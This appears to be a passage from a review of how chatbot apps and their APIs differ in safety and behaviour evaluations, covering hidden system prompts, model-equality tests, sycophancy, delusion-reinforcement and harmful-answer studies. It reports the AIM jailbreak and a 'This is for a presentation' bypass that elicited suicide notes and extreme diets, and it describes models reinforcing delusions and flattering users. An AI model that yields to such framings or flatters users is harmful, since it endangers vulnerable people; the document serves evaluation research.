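Pu and colleagues tested Health with GPT-5.3 in August 2026, without connecting any records. They selected Health by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. The Health answers were slightly easier to read than ordinary ChatGPT answers from April, but included much the same diagnoses, tests and referrals. This suggests that Health made little difference for a new user with nothing connected. The test does not show how Health answers when it can read a user's records, which is the main reason to use it.

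### Hidden text in the API

Developers have reported other parts of the hidden API message in which Willison found the current date. According to *TO OPENAI*, an August 2025 complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, the message told GPT-5 that it was running through an API and should avoid heavy formatting, such as Markdown and tables, unless asked. If the report is accurate, some of the difference in style between ChatGPT and the API came from an instruction that existed only in the API.

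Another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, reproduces hidden text for GPT-5.2. That text sets a default answer length of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the caller's instructions can override. A shorter answer may omit a warning or a dangerous detail, so a default like this could raise or lower safety scores.

The date alone can affect a test. If a scenario takes place in 2024 and the hidden text gives a date in 2026, the model has a clue that the scenario is artificial. Because the date changes daily, identical requests sent on different days also give the model different input. The exact wording of these hidden messages is uncertain because developers obtained them from the models themselves, but xAI has published the prefix prompts for its API.

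### Altered models on other companies' servers

A third-party host may also alter a model's weights, for example by storing them with less numerical precision to save money (quantization). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from the model's answers alone.

The method compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. One comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the API under test. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which the tokens match. It then calculates

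D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the API answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two collections)

If both collections come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew two collections from the trusted model and calculated D for each pair. They concluded that the API differed from the trusted model if its D was larger than 95% of these values. When extra samples are too expensive, researchers can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two collections.

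Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and an average of 10 answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. The test detected quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

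In summer 2024, they then tested 31 combinations of host and model, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would produce only one or two such results. Some hosts' answers were further from the original than those of a different model. Each check cost less than $1.

These figures describe Llama hosting in 2024 and are weak evidence about the same companies today, but the problem persists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from the official models' on mathematics and science tests. A second method, which identifies models by their characteristic responses, broadly supported the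 results.

The test can also compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones, so a researcher who saved enough earlier answers could check whether a supposedly fixed model had changed. The test would not identify the cause of a change, since new weights, a new hidden prompt and different sampling settings can all change the answers. Its results would also apply only to the prompts tested. An API could pass the test with Wikipedia passages and still respond differently to requests for dangerous information, so a safety study would need to run the test on its own prompts.

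## Matched tests of chat apps and APIs

A matched test sends the same prompts to a chat app and the closest available API model, keeping as many settings as possible the same. It measures the combined effect of every layer that differs between the two, but it doesn't show which layer caused a difference.

A gap between the app and the API does not necessarily spoil a version comparison. Let A₁ and A₂ be the API scores of the old and new versions, C₁ and C₂ their scores in the chat app, and G the gap for each version, A − C. Then

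A₂ − A₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (G₂ − G₁)

An API study can mislead about how an app changed between versions if the gap between API and app scores also changed. If the API scores 5 points higher than the app for both versions, the gaps cancel out and the API test measures the app's change correctly. If the gap is 5 points for the old version and zero for the new one, the API test understates the app's improvement by 5 points.

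### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the largest matched test so far, collecting roughly 100,000 answers between March and May 2026. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

Six of the nine benchmarks cover general abilities such as science, arithmetic and common sense. Of the other three, AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge and BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The third, AITA, measures sycophancy with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum sided with the writer of each original post, and AITA pairs that post with a version rewritten to put the writer in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions.

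The researchers' software typed each question into a new chat in a real browser. It waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to the apps and the APIs within seconds of each other. This precaution was useful because OpenAI changed the "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" alias on 16 March, during the collection period. The researchers ran every question five times on each side and rotated the runs among several accounts.

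On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Results on individual benchmarks were less uniform. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, did better in the app on BBQ, AITA and the common-sense test HellaSwag.

Sycophancy had the largest average gap between the API and the apps. The systems passed 79.1% of the AITA pairs through the API and 67.2% in the apps. Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate was 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app. Someone who tested Haiku only through the API would have greatly underestimated how often the app told people on both sides of a story that they were right.

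The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the apps. The least consistent case was GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to. It scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app, where two runs agreed only 77.5% of the time. Less reasoning in the app would not fully explain the lower score, because GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API even with reasoning turned off. ChatGPT may have sent some questions to another model. The researchers limited their query rate and found no significant effect of the account used, but could not rule this out.

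The systems' rankings also differed between the apps and the APIs. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.07 on the arithmetic test to 0.96 on AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

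The average probably overstates how much the app itself reorders the systems. On the arithmetic test, all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, so repeating the API test might also have changed the order. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the order was almost the same in the app and the API.

### Adding the system prompts

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating copies of the app's system prompt to the API requests. This lowered the API's consistency from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not statistically significantly different from the apps' 94.8%.

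The prompts did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy gap between app and API. The paper's text gives an average absolute gap of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 gaps in its detailed results, one for each combination of system and benchmark, gives about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The figures in the text may be averages over individual questions instead.

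However, the prompts changed the answers, sometimes by a lot. The table shows the share of AITA pairs that each system passed, so a higher figure means less sycophancy.

| System | API | API with circulated prompt | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
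| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The circulated prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking close to its result in the app. It made Gemini even more sycophantic than it was in its app, and it moved Claude Opus away from its app result. On HellaSwag, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.3% without the prompt, 63.0% with it and 91.3% in the app. Either the circulated text differs from the prompt ChatGPT used, or another part of the app offsets its effect.

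The experiment therefore shows that researchers can't recreate the apps with the prompts they have. The real system prompts might have closed more of the gap, so they could still account for a large part of it.

The researchers also found that changing the temperature or a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy, and that changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. To save money, they tested these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were fairly small. Nobody has checked whether the same settings could explain the much larger gaps on AITA and WinoGrande.

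Differences in reasoning effort may matter most for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The paper's list of matched models gives a thinking level for each Gemini system but no reasoning effort for GPT-5.4. If the app and the API used different amounts of reasoning, that difference would explain part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's gap.

### Is the gap as large as a version difference?

Wang and colleagues conclude that, for ChatGPT, the difference between the app and the API is about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They base this on two average differences across the nine benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points higher through the API than in the app. When both were tested through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by 4.5 points.

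The 5.0 is a signed mean, in which gains and losses can cancel out, while the 4.5 is a mean absolute difference, which counts both as positive. The signed mean for the version difference is only −1.3 points, because the newer model scored lower on eight benchmarks but 14.4 points higher on AITA.

The mismatch doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better through the API on all nine benchmarks, so its mean absolute gap is the same as its mean signed gap, 5.0. Switching between the app and the API made a bigger difference than switching versions, whether measured by the mean absolute gap (5.0 against 4.5) or the mean signed gap (5.0 against 1.3).

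The conclusion also depends heavily on the erratic WinoGrande result. Without that benchmark, the mean absolute gap between app and API falls to 3.3 points and the version difference falls to about 4.0, making the version difference the larger of the two. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and turning off the newer model's reasoning made the upgrade an unusual one.

The same data can be used to test more directly whether API results lead to the right conclusion about a new version. The table compares GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.4 Thinking for each way of accessing the models, weighting the nine benchmarks equally.

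| | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.7% | 84.7% |
| Change | +3.7 points | +0.8 points |

The improvement looks more than four times as large through the API as in the app. Without WinoGrande, the improvements are closer, at 4.3 points through the API and 2.4 in the app. Some of the change comes from comparing a fast model with a reasoning model, but ChatGPT users who switched from one to the other made the same comparison.

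Results on the two benchmarks closest to safety also differed between the API and the app. On AITA, the pass rate rose by 17.2 points through the API and by 5.0 points in the app. On BBQ, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.8% through the API but fell from 93.9% to 90.8% in the app. A study of stereotyping could have reported a small improvement or a larger decline, depending only on whether it used the API or the app.

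### Two safety benchmarks, with and without web search

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven areas of safety. They sent the same questions to ChatGPT, without logging in, and to the API. They ran each question on both three times with web search off and three times with it on, for a total of 4,812 answers.

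| Share of correct answers | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search off, the API was slightly more accurate on both benchmarks, although the BBQ difference was not quite statistically significant. Turning on search reduced accuracy in every case, but the API's accuracy fell much more on SafetyBench, so the app was more accurate there.

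With search off, the app answered 85.9% of SafetyBench questions correctly and the API 88.5%. The paper describes the app as roughly half as likely as the API to answer correctly, but this misreads an odds ratio of 0.53, which compares odds rather than probabilities.

Encarnación and colleagues also checked whether the app and the API differed from each other more than repeated runs of either one did. On SafetyBench with search off, two API runs chose different answers 4.3% of the time, two app runs 8.2% of the time, and an API run and an app run 10.3% of the time. The pattern was the same on both benchmarks and in both search conditions, so chance alone doesn't account for the disagreement.

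On BBQ, Wang's team found GPT-5.3 Instant 2.5 points more accurate in the app than through the API, while Encarnación's team found it 2.8 points less accurate in the app. Both teams used the same API alias, but they drew different samples of questions, and one used Enterprise accounts while the other stayed logged out. The direction of the gap may therefore depend on the account or the sample, even for a single model and benchmark.

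Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of refusals. The model declined to answer only six times in the study, all on BBQ with search off. Such questions rarely involve harmful requests, so they may never trigger the filters that make an app behave differently from an API.

### Long conversations about delusions and conspiracies

Short questions may also miss problems that build up over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages, most of them about conspiracies or signs of mania and psychosis. In one message, a user who has slept for two hours reports that lifts keep stopping at the floor the user was thinking of, and asks for a plan to use this state.

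Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, a trusting person who was willing to be led into delusional thinking but would not start it. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API. For the app, research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as pushing back. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several instances in one reply. The table gives the average total strength per reply.

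| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 scored slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations in each group, the difference in its negative behaviour is well within the margin of error.

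As a result, API testing overstated the improvement between the two versions. Negative behaviour fell by 10.75 through the API and by 5.14 in the app. The drop in the app is still large, so the finding that GPT-5 behaved less harmfully holds in both the app and the API.

Through the API, the positive behaviours rose from almost nothing with GPT-4o to 5.05 with GPT-5. In the app they rose from 2.39 to 3.22, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The contrast was clearest for referrals to outside help. In the API test, GPT-4o almost never made them and GPT-5 often did, but in the app the two models had nearly the same average.

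The timing of those referrals did change in the app, where GPT-4o's peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation. The average may understate the value of late referrals to a user whose delusions are getting worse.

#### Possible reasons for the GPT-4o gap

One possible explanation is ChatGPT's router for sensitive messages, which OpenAI was testing by late September 2025. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this router also worked on API requests. If it was active during their app tests, GPT-5 or a reasoning model may have written some of the milder replies attributed to GPT-4o. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app at first calmed the user and recommended professional help, but began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh turn. Either a switch between models or a single model following the user's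 lead could produce this change.

Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, and this may also have contributed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a study of chatbots' views on a pseudo-scientific claim, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

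The gap also depended on conversation length. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the app, but after about 15 turns the difference had disappeared. A five-turn test would have made the app look considerably safer than a 20-turn test did.

#### How far the graders agreed

The two research assistants agreed only moderately. Across all eight behaviours, the correlation between their scores for individual replies was 0.41. It rose to 0.52 when the researchers combined the scores into positive and negative totals. Agreement was fairly good on referrals to help, at 0.68, and close to zero on harmful advice, at 0.09.

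GPT-5 also graded the conversations, and each human grader agreed with GPT-5 more than with the other human. The overall pattern was the same for all three graders, so the main comparisons are more reliable than the scores for single behaviours. However, the assistant who ran a conversation in the app knew which model was answering, which could have influenced the grades.

#### The reversal between August and October

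Kirgis and colleagues based their method on Spiral-Bench, a benchmark whose creator had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025. They compared those results with their own API tests from early October, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones by about ten to one in August, but in October the positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones by a similar order of magnitude.

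GPT-4o's API results stayed roughly the same between the two dates. A change in the test itself is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both models.

The API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", was an alias, so OpenAI may have replaced the model behind it. If so, the replacement was probably the 3 October update. Only the name is certain to have stayed the same, though Kirgis and colleagues present the result as the same model and version changing within two months.

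The test date could have mattered more than whether the test used the app or the API. In October, GPT-5's negative behaviour was similar in both, but two API tests of "GPT-5" seven or eight weeks apart gave opposite results.

### Rating a pseudo-scientific claim

On four occasions between October 2025 and February 2026, Scarso and colleagues asked Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100 and to answer with a single number. The statement starts from accepted ideas about evolution and ends with the claim that migration and mixing erode the evolutionary benefits of ethnic solidarity, which mainstream biology does not support.

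The researchers also included a correct statement about natural selection and a false one about inheriting acquired traits. All the models rated the correct statement at 95 to 100 and the false one at 0 to 5, so a general weakness in biology does not explain their ratings of the ethnonationalist claim.

Grok's results were the most unusual. The table gives its average ratings of that claim.

| Dates | Model | API | Web |
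|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first period, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. A week later they ranged from about 70 to 75, while the API average had not changed. xAI published no explanation. Scarso and colleagues call the change a "silent patch" and note that on 7 November Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts.

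Another possibility is that xAI had begun to answer web users with a Fast model under the Grok 4 label. Later that month, the cheaper Grok 4 Fast rated the claim exactly 70 in every API run, very close to the new web average, so such a switch would have changed the web ratings in much the same way. The study can't distinguish a model switch from a new prompt.

During November, the result of comparing Grok 4 with Grok 4.1 Fast would have depended entirely on whether researchers used the API or the web. The average rating tripled through the API, from 24.8 to 74.8, but barely changed on the web, from 71.0 to 71.7. Researchers using the API would have blamed the new version for endorsing pseudo-science, although web users had been getting similarly high ratings from the product before its name changed.

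The February average of 5.5 comes from 15 web answers, of which 13 were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. In one run the model first answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a considered judgement, partly because Grok's reasoning modes on the web gave moderate ratings and never 0. A new filter or instruction could also have produced the zeros. Either way, the web version had stopped endorsing the claim in most runs, and an API test would have missed this.

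The other models' gaps were smaller and varied in direction. In February, Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim at 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while GPT-5.2 gave almost the same rating in both places. In early November, GPT-4.1's rating had been more favourable to the claim through the API, at 34.7 against 12.6 on the web.

#### Refusals on one surface only

Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend scientific credibility to an ideologically loaded framing. Through the API, the same version rated it 25 in all 20 runs. GPT-5.1 Chat, by contrast, never refused on the web but refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February.

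Scarso and colleagues argue that these refusals eroded in the next version of each model. For Claude, the result depends on whether the model was tested on the web or through the API. On the web, Opus 4.1 always refused, whereas Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 15. Through the API, Opus 4.1 never refused, and the rating fell from 25 to 15 with Opus 4.5. A researcher using the web version could report that Claude had become more willing to rate pseudo-science, while one using the API could report that it had become more sceptical of it.

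The study covers one claim from one field, and its prompts allowed only a number as an answer, which excluded the explanations that most users would see. The API runs used a temperature of 0, while the web settings were unknown. A difference in temperature could explain why ratings usually varied more on the web, but it can't easily explain a fall from 75 to mostly zeros.

### Health questions

The way a chatbot answers may change even when its advice stays much the same. Pu and colleagues tested both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on their 50 patients' questions, and several differences in style and behaviour between ChatGPT and the API reversed from one version to the other.

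| Feature of the answers | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.4, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 425 | 377 | 451 |
| School grade needed to read them | 8.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| Asked the user for more information | 54.0% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Stated a limit with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10.0% | 42.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |

Through the API, the newer version asked for further information more often than the older one, but in the app it asked less often. This could affect safety, because a follow-up question about symptoms can reveal an emergency. A researcher who tested only the API would have reported the wrong direction of change for ChatGPT users.

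The statements of limits rose by 32 points through the API and 19 in the app. The measure counts only two phrases, so it leaves out many other medical warnings.

The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, two answers both from the app or both from the API shared an average of 65% of these items, and an app answer and an API answer shared 62%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 62% and 59%. The study did not judge whether the advice was correct, so similar lists don't guarantee equally safe answers.

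The researchers used GPT-5.3 without reasoning or web search, and GPT-5.4 with both. The reversal therefore shows that the gap between app and API can change when the version and settings change together, but not that the new weights alone caused the change.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) tests how Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok step in to protect a user through the API, text apps and voice apps. All four models gave a medical directive in all 30 API responses and all 30 text-app responses. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. Testing only through the API would have shown no difference between the models on this measure.

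The API also did worse on what the paper calls safety confirmation, which none of the models' API responses included. The type of input does not fully explain the differences, because three of the four developers' APIs accepted the same spoken input as their voice apps.

### Personality questionnaires

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) is the weakest of these comparisons. It compared seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires through the API and the app. The models scored lower on hostility and aggression through the API. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the apps to have stronger safety restrictions.

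The app answers came from 15 Russian-speaking volunteers, who pasted the questionnaires into the chatbots they normally used. Ten used these chatbots daily, and the apps had memory functions. The API models had no record of earlier chats. Differences in memory could therefore explain the gap, even if the apps and the API used the same weights and system prompt.

The instructions also differed. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the app prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the respondent's state. One model appears as GPT-5.6 Luna in the paper's list of apps but as GPT-6 Luna in its record of API access, so the app and API tests may have used different versions.

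Fedorinina and colleagues examined whether chatbots take on their users' traits, and found that users' scores correlated with their chatbots' scores at 0.63 overall. This is weaker evidence of personalisation than it seems, because some scales may produce high scores, and others low ones, for almost everyone. A better test would also give each user's questionnaire to a chatbot on a fresh account and compare which chatbot's answers were closer to the user's.

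### The direction of the gaps and the identity of the models

All of these tests found differences between the app and the API, but they don't provide a standard correction for API results. On AITA, six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, yet GPT-4o reinforced delusions less in the app. Grok endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim more strongly on the web in early November 2025 and far less in February 2026. Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderation was somewhat more restrictive in the apps, but their judges disagreed about how much.

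Some of this variety comes from what each test measures. An app can give more warnings than the API and also agree with users more readily, so it may be safer on one test but not on another. Web search, account type and conversation length also changed the size or direction of the gap between app and API in at least one study.

In all of these studies, outside researchers could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same weights, and better controls can't remove this limit. They matched models by name, using the developers' documentation and the labels in the apps. OpenAI's documentation for its chat aliases gives the best support for a match. But even when it says that an alias points to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT", the app could still use a router, run an experiment on some accounts or use a different numerical precision on its servers.

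For other products, the match was closer to a guess. Scarso and colleagues compared the Grok Expert web mode with the API's Grok 4, but their list of tested models gives no API version for Grok Expert. If the two used different models, the 9.4-point gap between them includes the effect of different weights.

Statistical tests on the answers can't settle the question either, because they can detect a difference but not its cause. Agreement is also inconclusive. GPT-5.2 rated the pseudo-scientific claim at 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the web, but two different models could easily agree that closely on one question.

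## Which layer longitudinal safety studies have measured

Several well-known comparisons of ChatGPT versions tested the models through OpenAI's API rather than the ChatGPT app, but headlines or press statements then presented the results as findings about the chatbot. The conclusions such a comparison can support depend on the model identifiers, system prompt, filters and test dates, which readers often have to piece together.

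### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They queried the models through the API, sent only user messages, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested safety with 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly, and every reply was labelled by hand. It also repeated the questions with AIM, a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. The table shows the share of questions that each snapshot answered.

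| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| With the AIM jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

On the plain questions, GPT-4's drop of 16 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 answers to 8 could be due to chance.

Since the settings were the same for both snapshots, new weights are the most likely cause of the change in GPT-4's behavior. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer" in June, but could not observe one. GPT-4's refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that." Either further training or a separate filter could produce this stock reply.

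GPT-4's March snapshot answered 97.6% of 1,506 public opinion poll questions, and its June snapshot answered 22.1%. The June snapshot's lower answer rate on dangerous questions may therefore reflect a greater general tendency to decline, rather than a better ability to recognise danger. However, OpenAI may have wanted the model to avoid answering opinion polls, so the two changes could have separate causes.

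To measure random variation, the researchers also ran each snapshot twice. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of GPT-3.5's poll answers differed, compared with 2.8% between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs. Few later studies have included such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of changes in deployed models, including those by Chen et al. and Kirgis et al., and finds that none reports how small a change its method could detect.

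#### Capability and behaviour

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that it showed a change in how the model responded to particular prompts (its behaviour), not a loss in what it could do when prompted well (its capability).

In the paper's coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks. But the model had become better at these problems. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% between snapshots.

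The mathematics result is also weaker evidence of lost ability than it looks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the June snapshot labelled almost every number composite and usually skipped the step-by-step reasoning requested in the prompt. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "composite" would score 50% whatever its mathematical ability.

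A refusal rate also measures behaviour. The June GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive questions when asked plainly and 31% with the jailbreak, so its refusals did not mean it lacked the information. The study supports the claim that the June snapshot of GPT-4 declined more sensitive questions than the March one when queried through the API with default instructions. It can't show how often ChatGPT's users received such refusals.

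### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, tested GPT-4o through both ChatGPT and the API. Researchers registered three free ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and recorded conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. To test at a larger scale, they sent the 60 planned prompts from these conversations to the API 20 times each. They judged 638 of the 1,200 API answers (53%) harmful.

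In October 2025, CCDH published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. CCDH sent each model 120 prompts on similar subjects, as Quinn reported in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). For example, when asked for a fictional suicide note to parents, GPT-5 wrote one and GPT-4o refused.

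Landymore reports OpenAI's response in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. The company objected that the study used the API and not the chatbot, which supposedly has more safeguards. It also said the results did not reflect changes to ChatGPT in early October: an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls.

Neither article gives the API identifiers, system prompt, temperature or test dates. The identifier alone could matter a lot, because "GPT-5" in the API could mean either the reasoning model or the chat model behind the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest".

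#### What OpenAI's objections change

The objection about dates has some support, since the October version of GPT-5 Instant did better on self-harm than the August version in OpenAI's own tests. But the October update does not invalidate a finding about the earlier GPT-5, which people had been using for two months.

OpenAI's objection about the API applies less to the comparison between the models than to the percentages. If CCDH tested both models through the API, both lacked the app's safeguards. The difference between them in the app could have been smaller, larger or reversed. In the long conversations that Kirgis and colleagues tested, GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, while GPT-5 behaved about the same in both. If CCDH's prompts had followed that pattern, GPT-5 would have compared even worse with GPT-4o in the app. Those prompts were very different from the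 long conversations, so this is only a possibility, but it means the objection doesn't necessarily favour GPT-5.

Still, CCDH tested the API, so its figures do not describe the app, though some coverage treated them as if they did. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), a summary of CCDH's statement, GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses "when integrated into ChatGPT".

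The app also gave harmful answers in a separate test. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 16 September 2025. They sometimes added "This is for a presentation" to get past the chatbot's reluctance. ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. The test can't support a version comparison because it did not include GPT-4o and the researchers selected the 20 most harmful answers instead of measuring a rate. It also took place before the October update.

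#### How much 63 against 52 can show

The difference between 63 and 52 harmful answers out of 120 is 9.2 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is 120, the standard error for two independent samples is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 6.4 points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 9.2 ± 12.6 points, or about −3 to +22. The data are compatible with a large increase in harmful answers, no change, or a small decrease.

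However, this calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Let a be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and b the number on which only GPT-4o did. The totals fix a − b at 11, but the precision depends on a + b:

standard error = √[a + b − (a − b)²/n] / n

If the models usually failed on the same prompts, so that a = 15 and b = 4, the interval would run from +2 to +16 points, which excludes zero. If the failures were unrelated, a would be about 36 and b about 25, and the interval would again be −3 to +22. The news articles give only the totals, but a table of the 120 pairs of labels would give a and b, and therefore the interval.

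Repeating each prompt would also help. CCDH had done this earlier in *Fake Friend*, but its October comparison counted one answer per prompt for each model.

According to Quinn, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the risky conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be chance. But GPT-4o's figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which 297 of its 638 harmful answers (47%) suggested a follow-up. Even as a share of all 1,200 answers, those 297 make up 25%, well above 9%. CCDH may have defined the behaviour differently in October, used different prompts or reached a different version of GPT-4o.

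The main result is just as sensitive to the baseline. GPT-5's rate in October was 53%, which was 10 points above GPT-4o's rate in the same report but equal to GPT-4o's rate in *Fake Friend*. The October baseline is better because both models answered the same prompts, but GPT-4o's two results also differ by 10 points, as much as the difference between the models that made headlines.

### The argument over API tests

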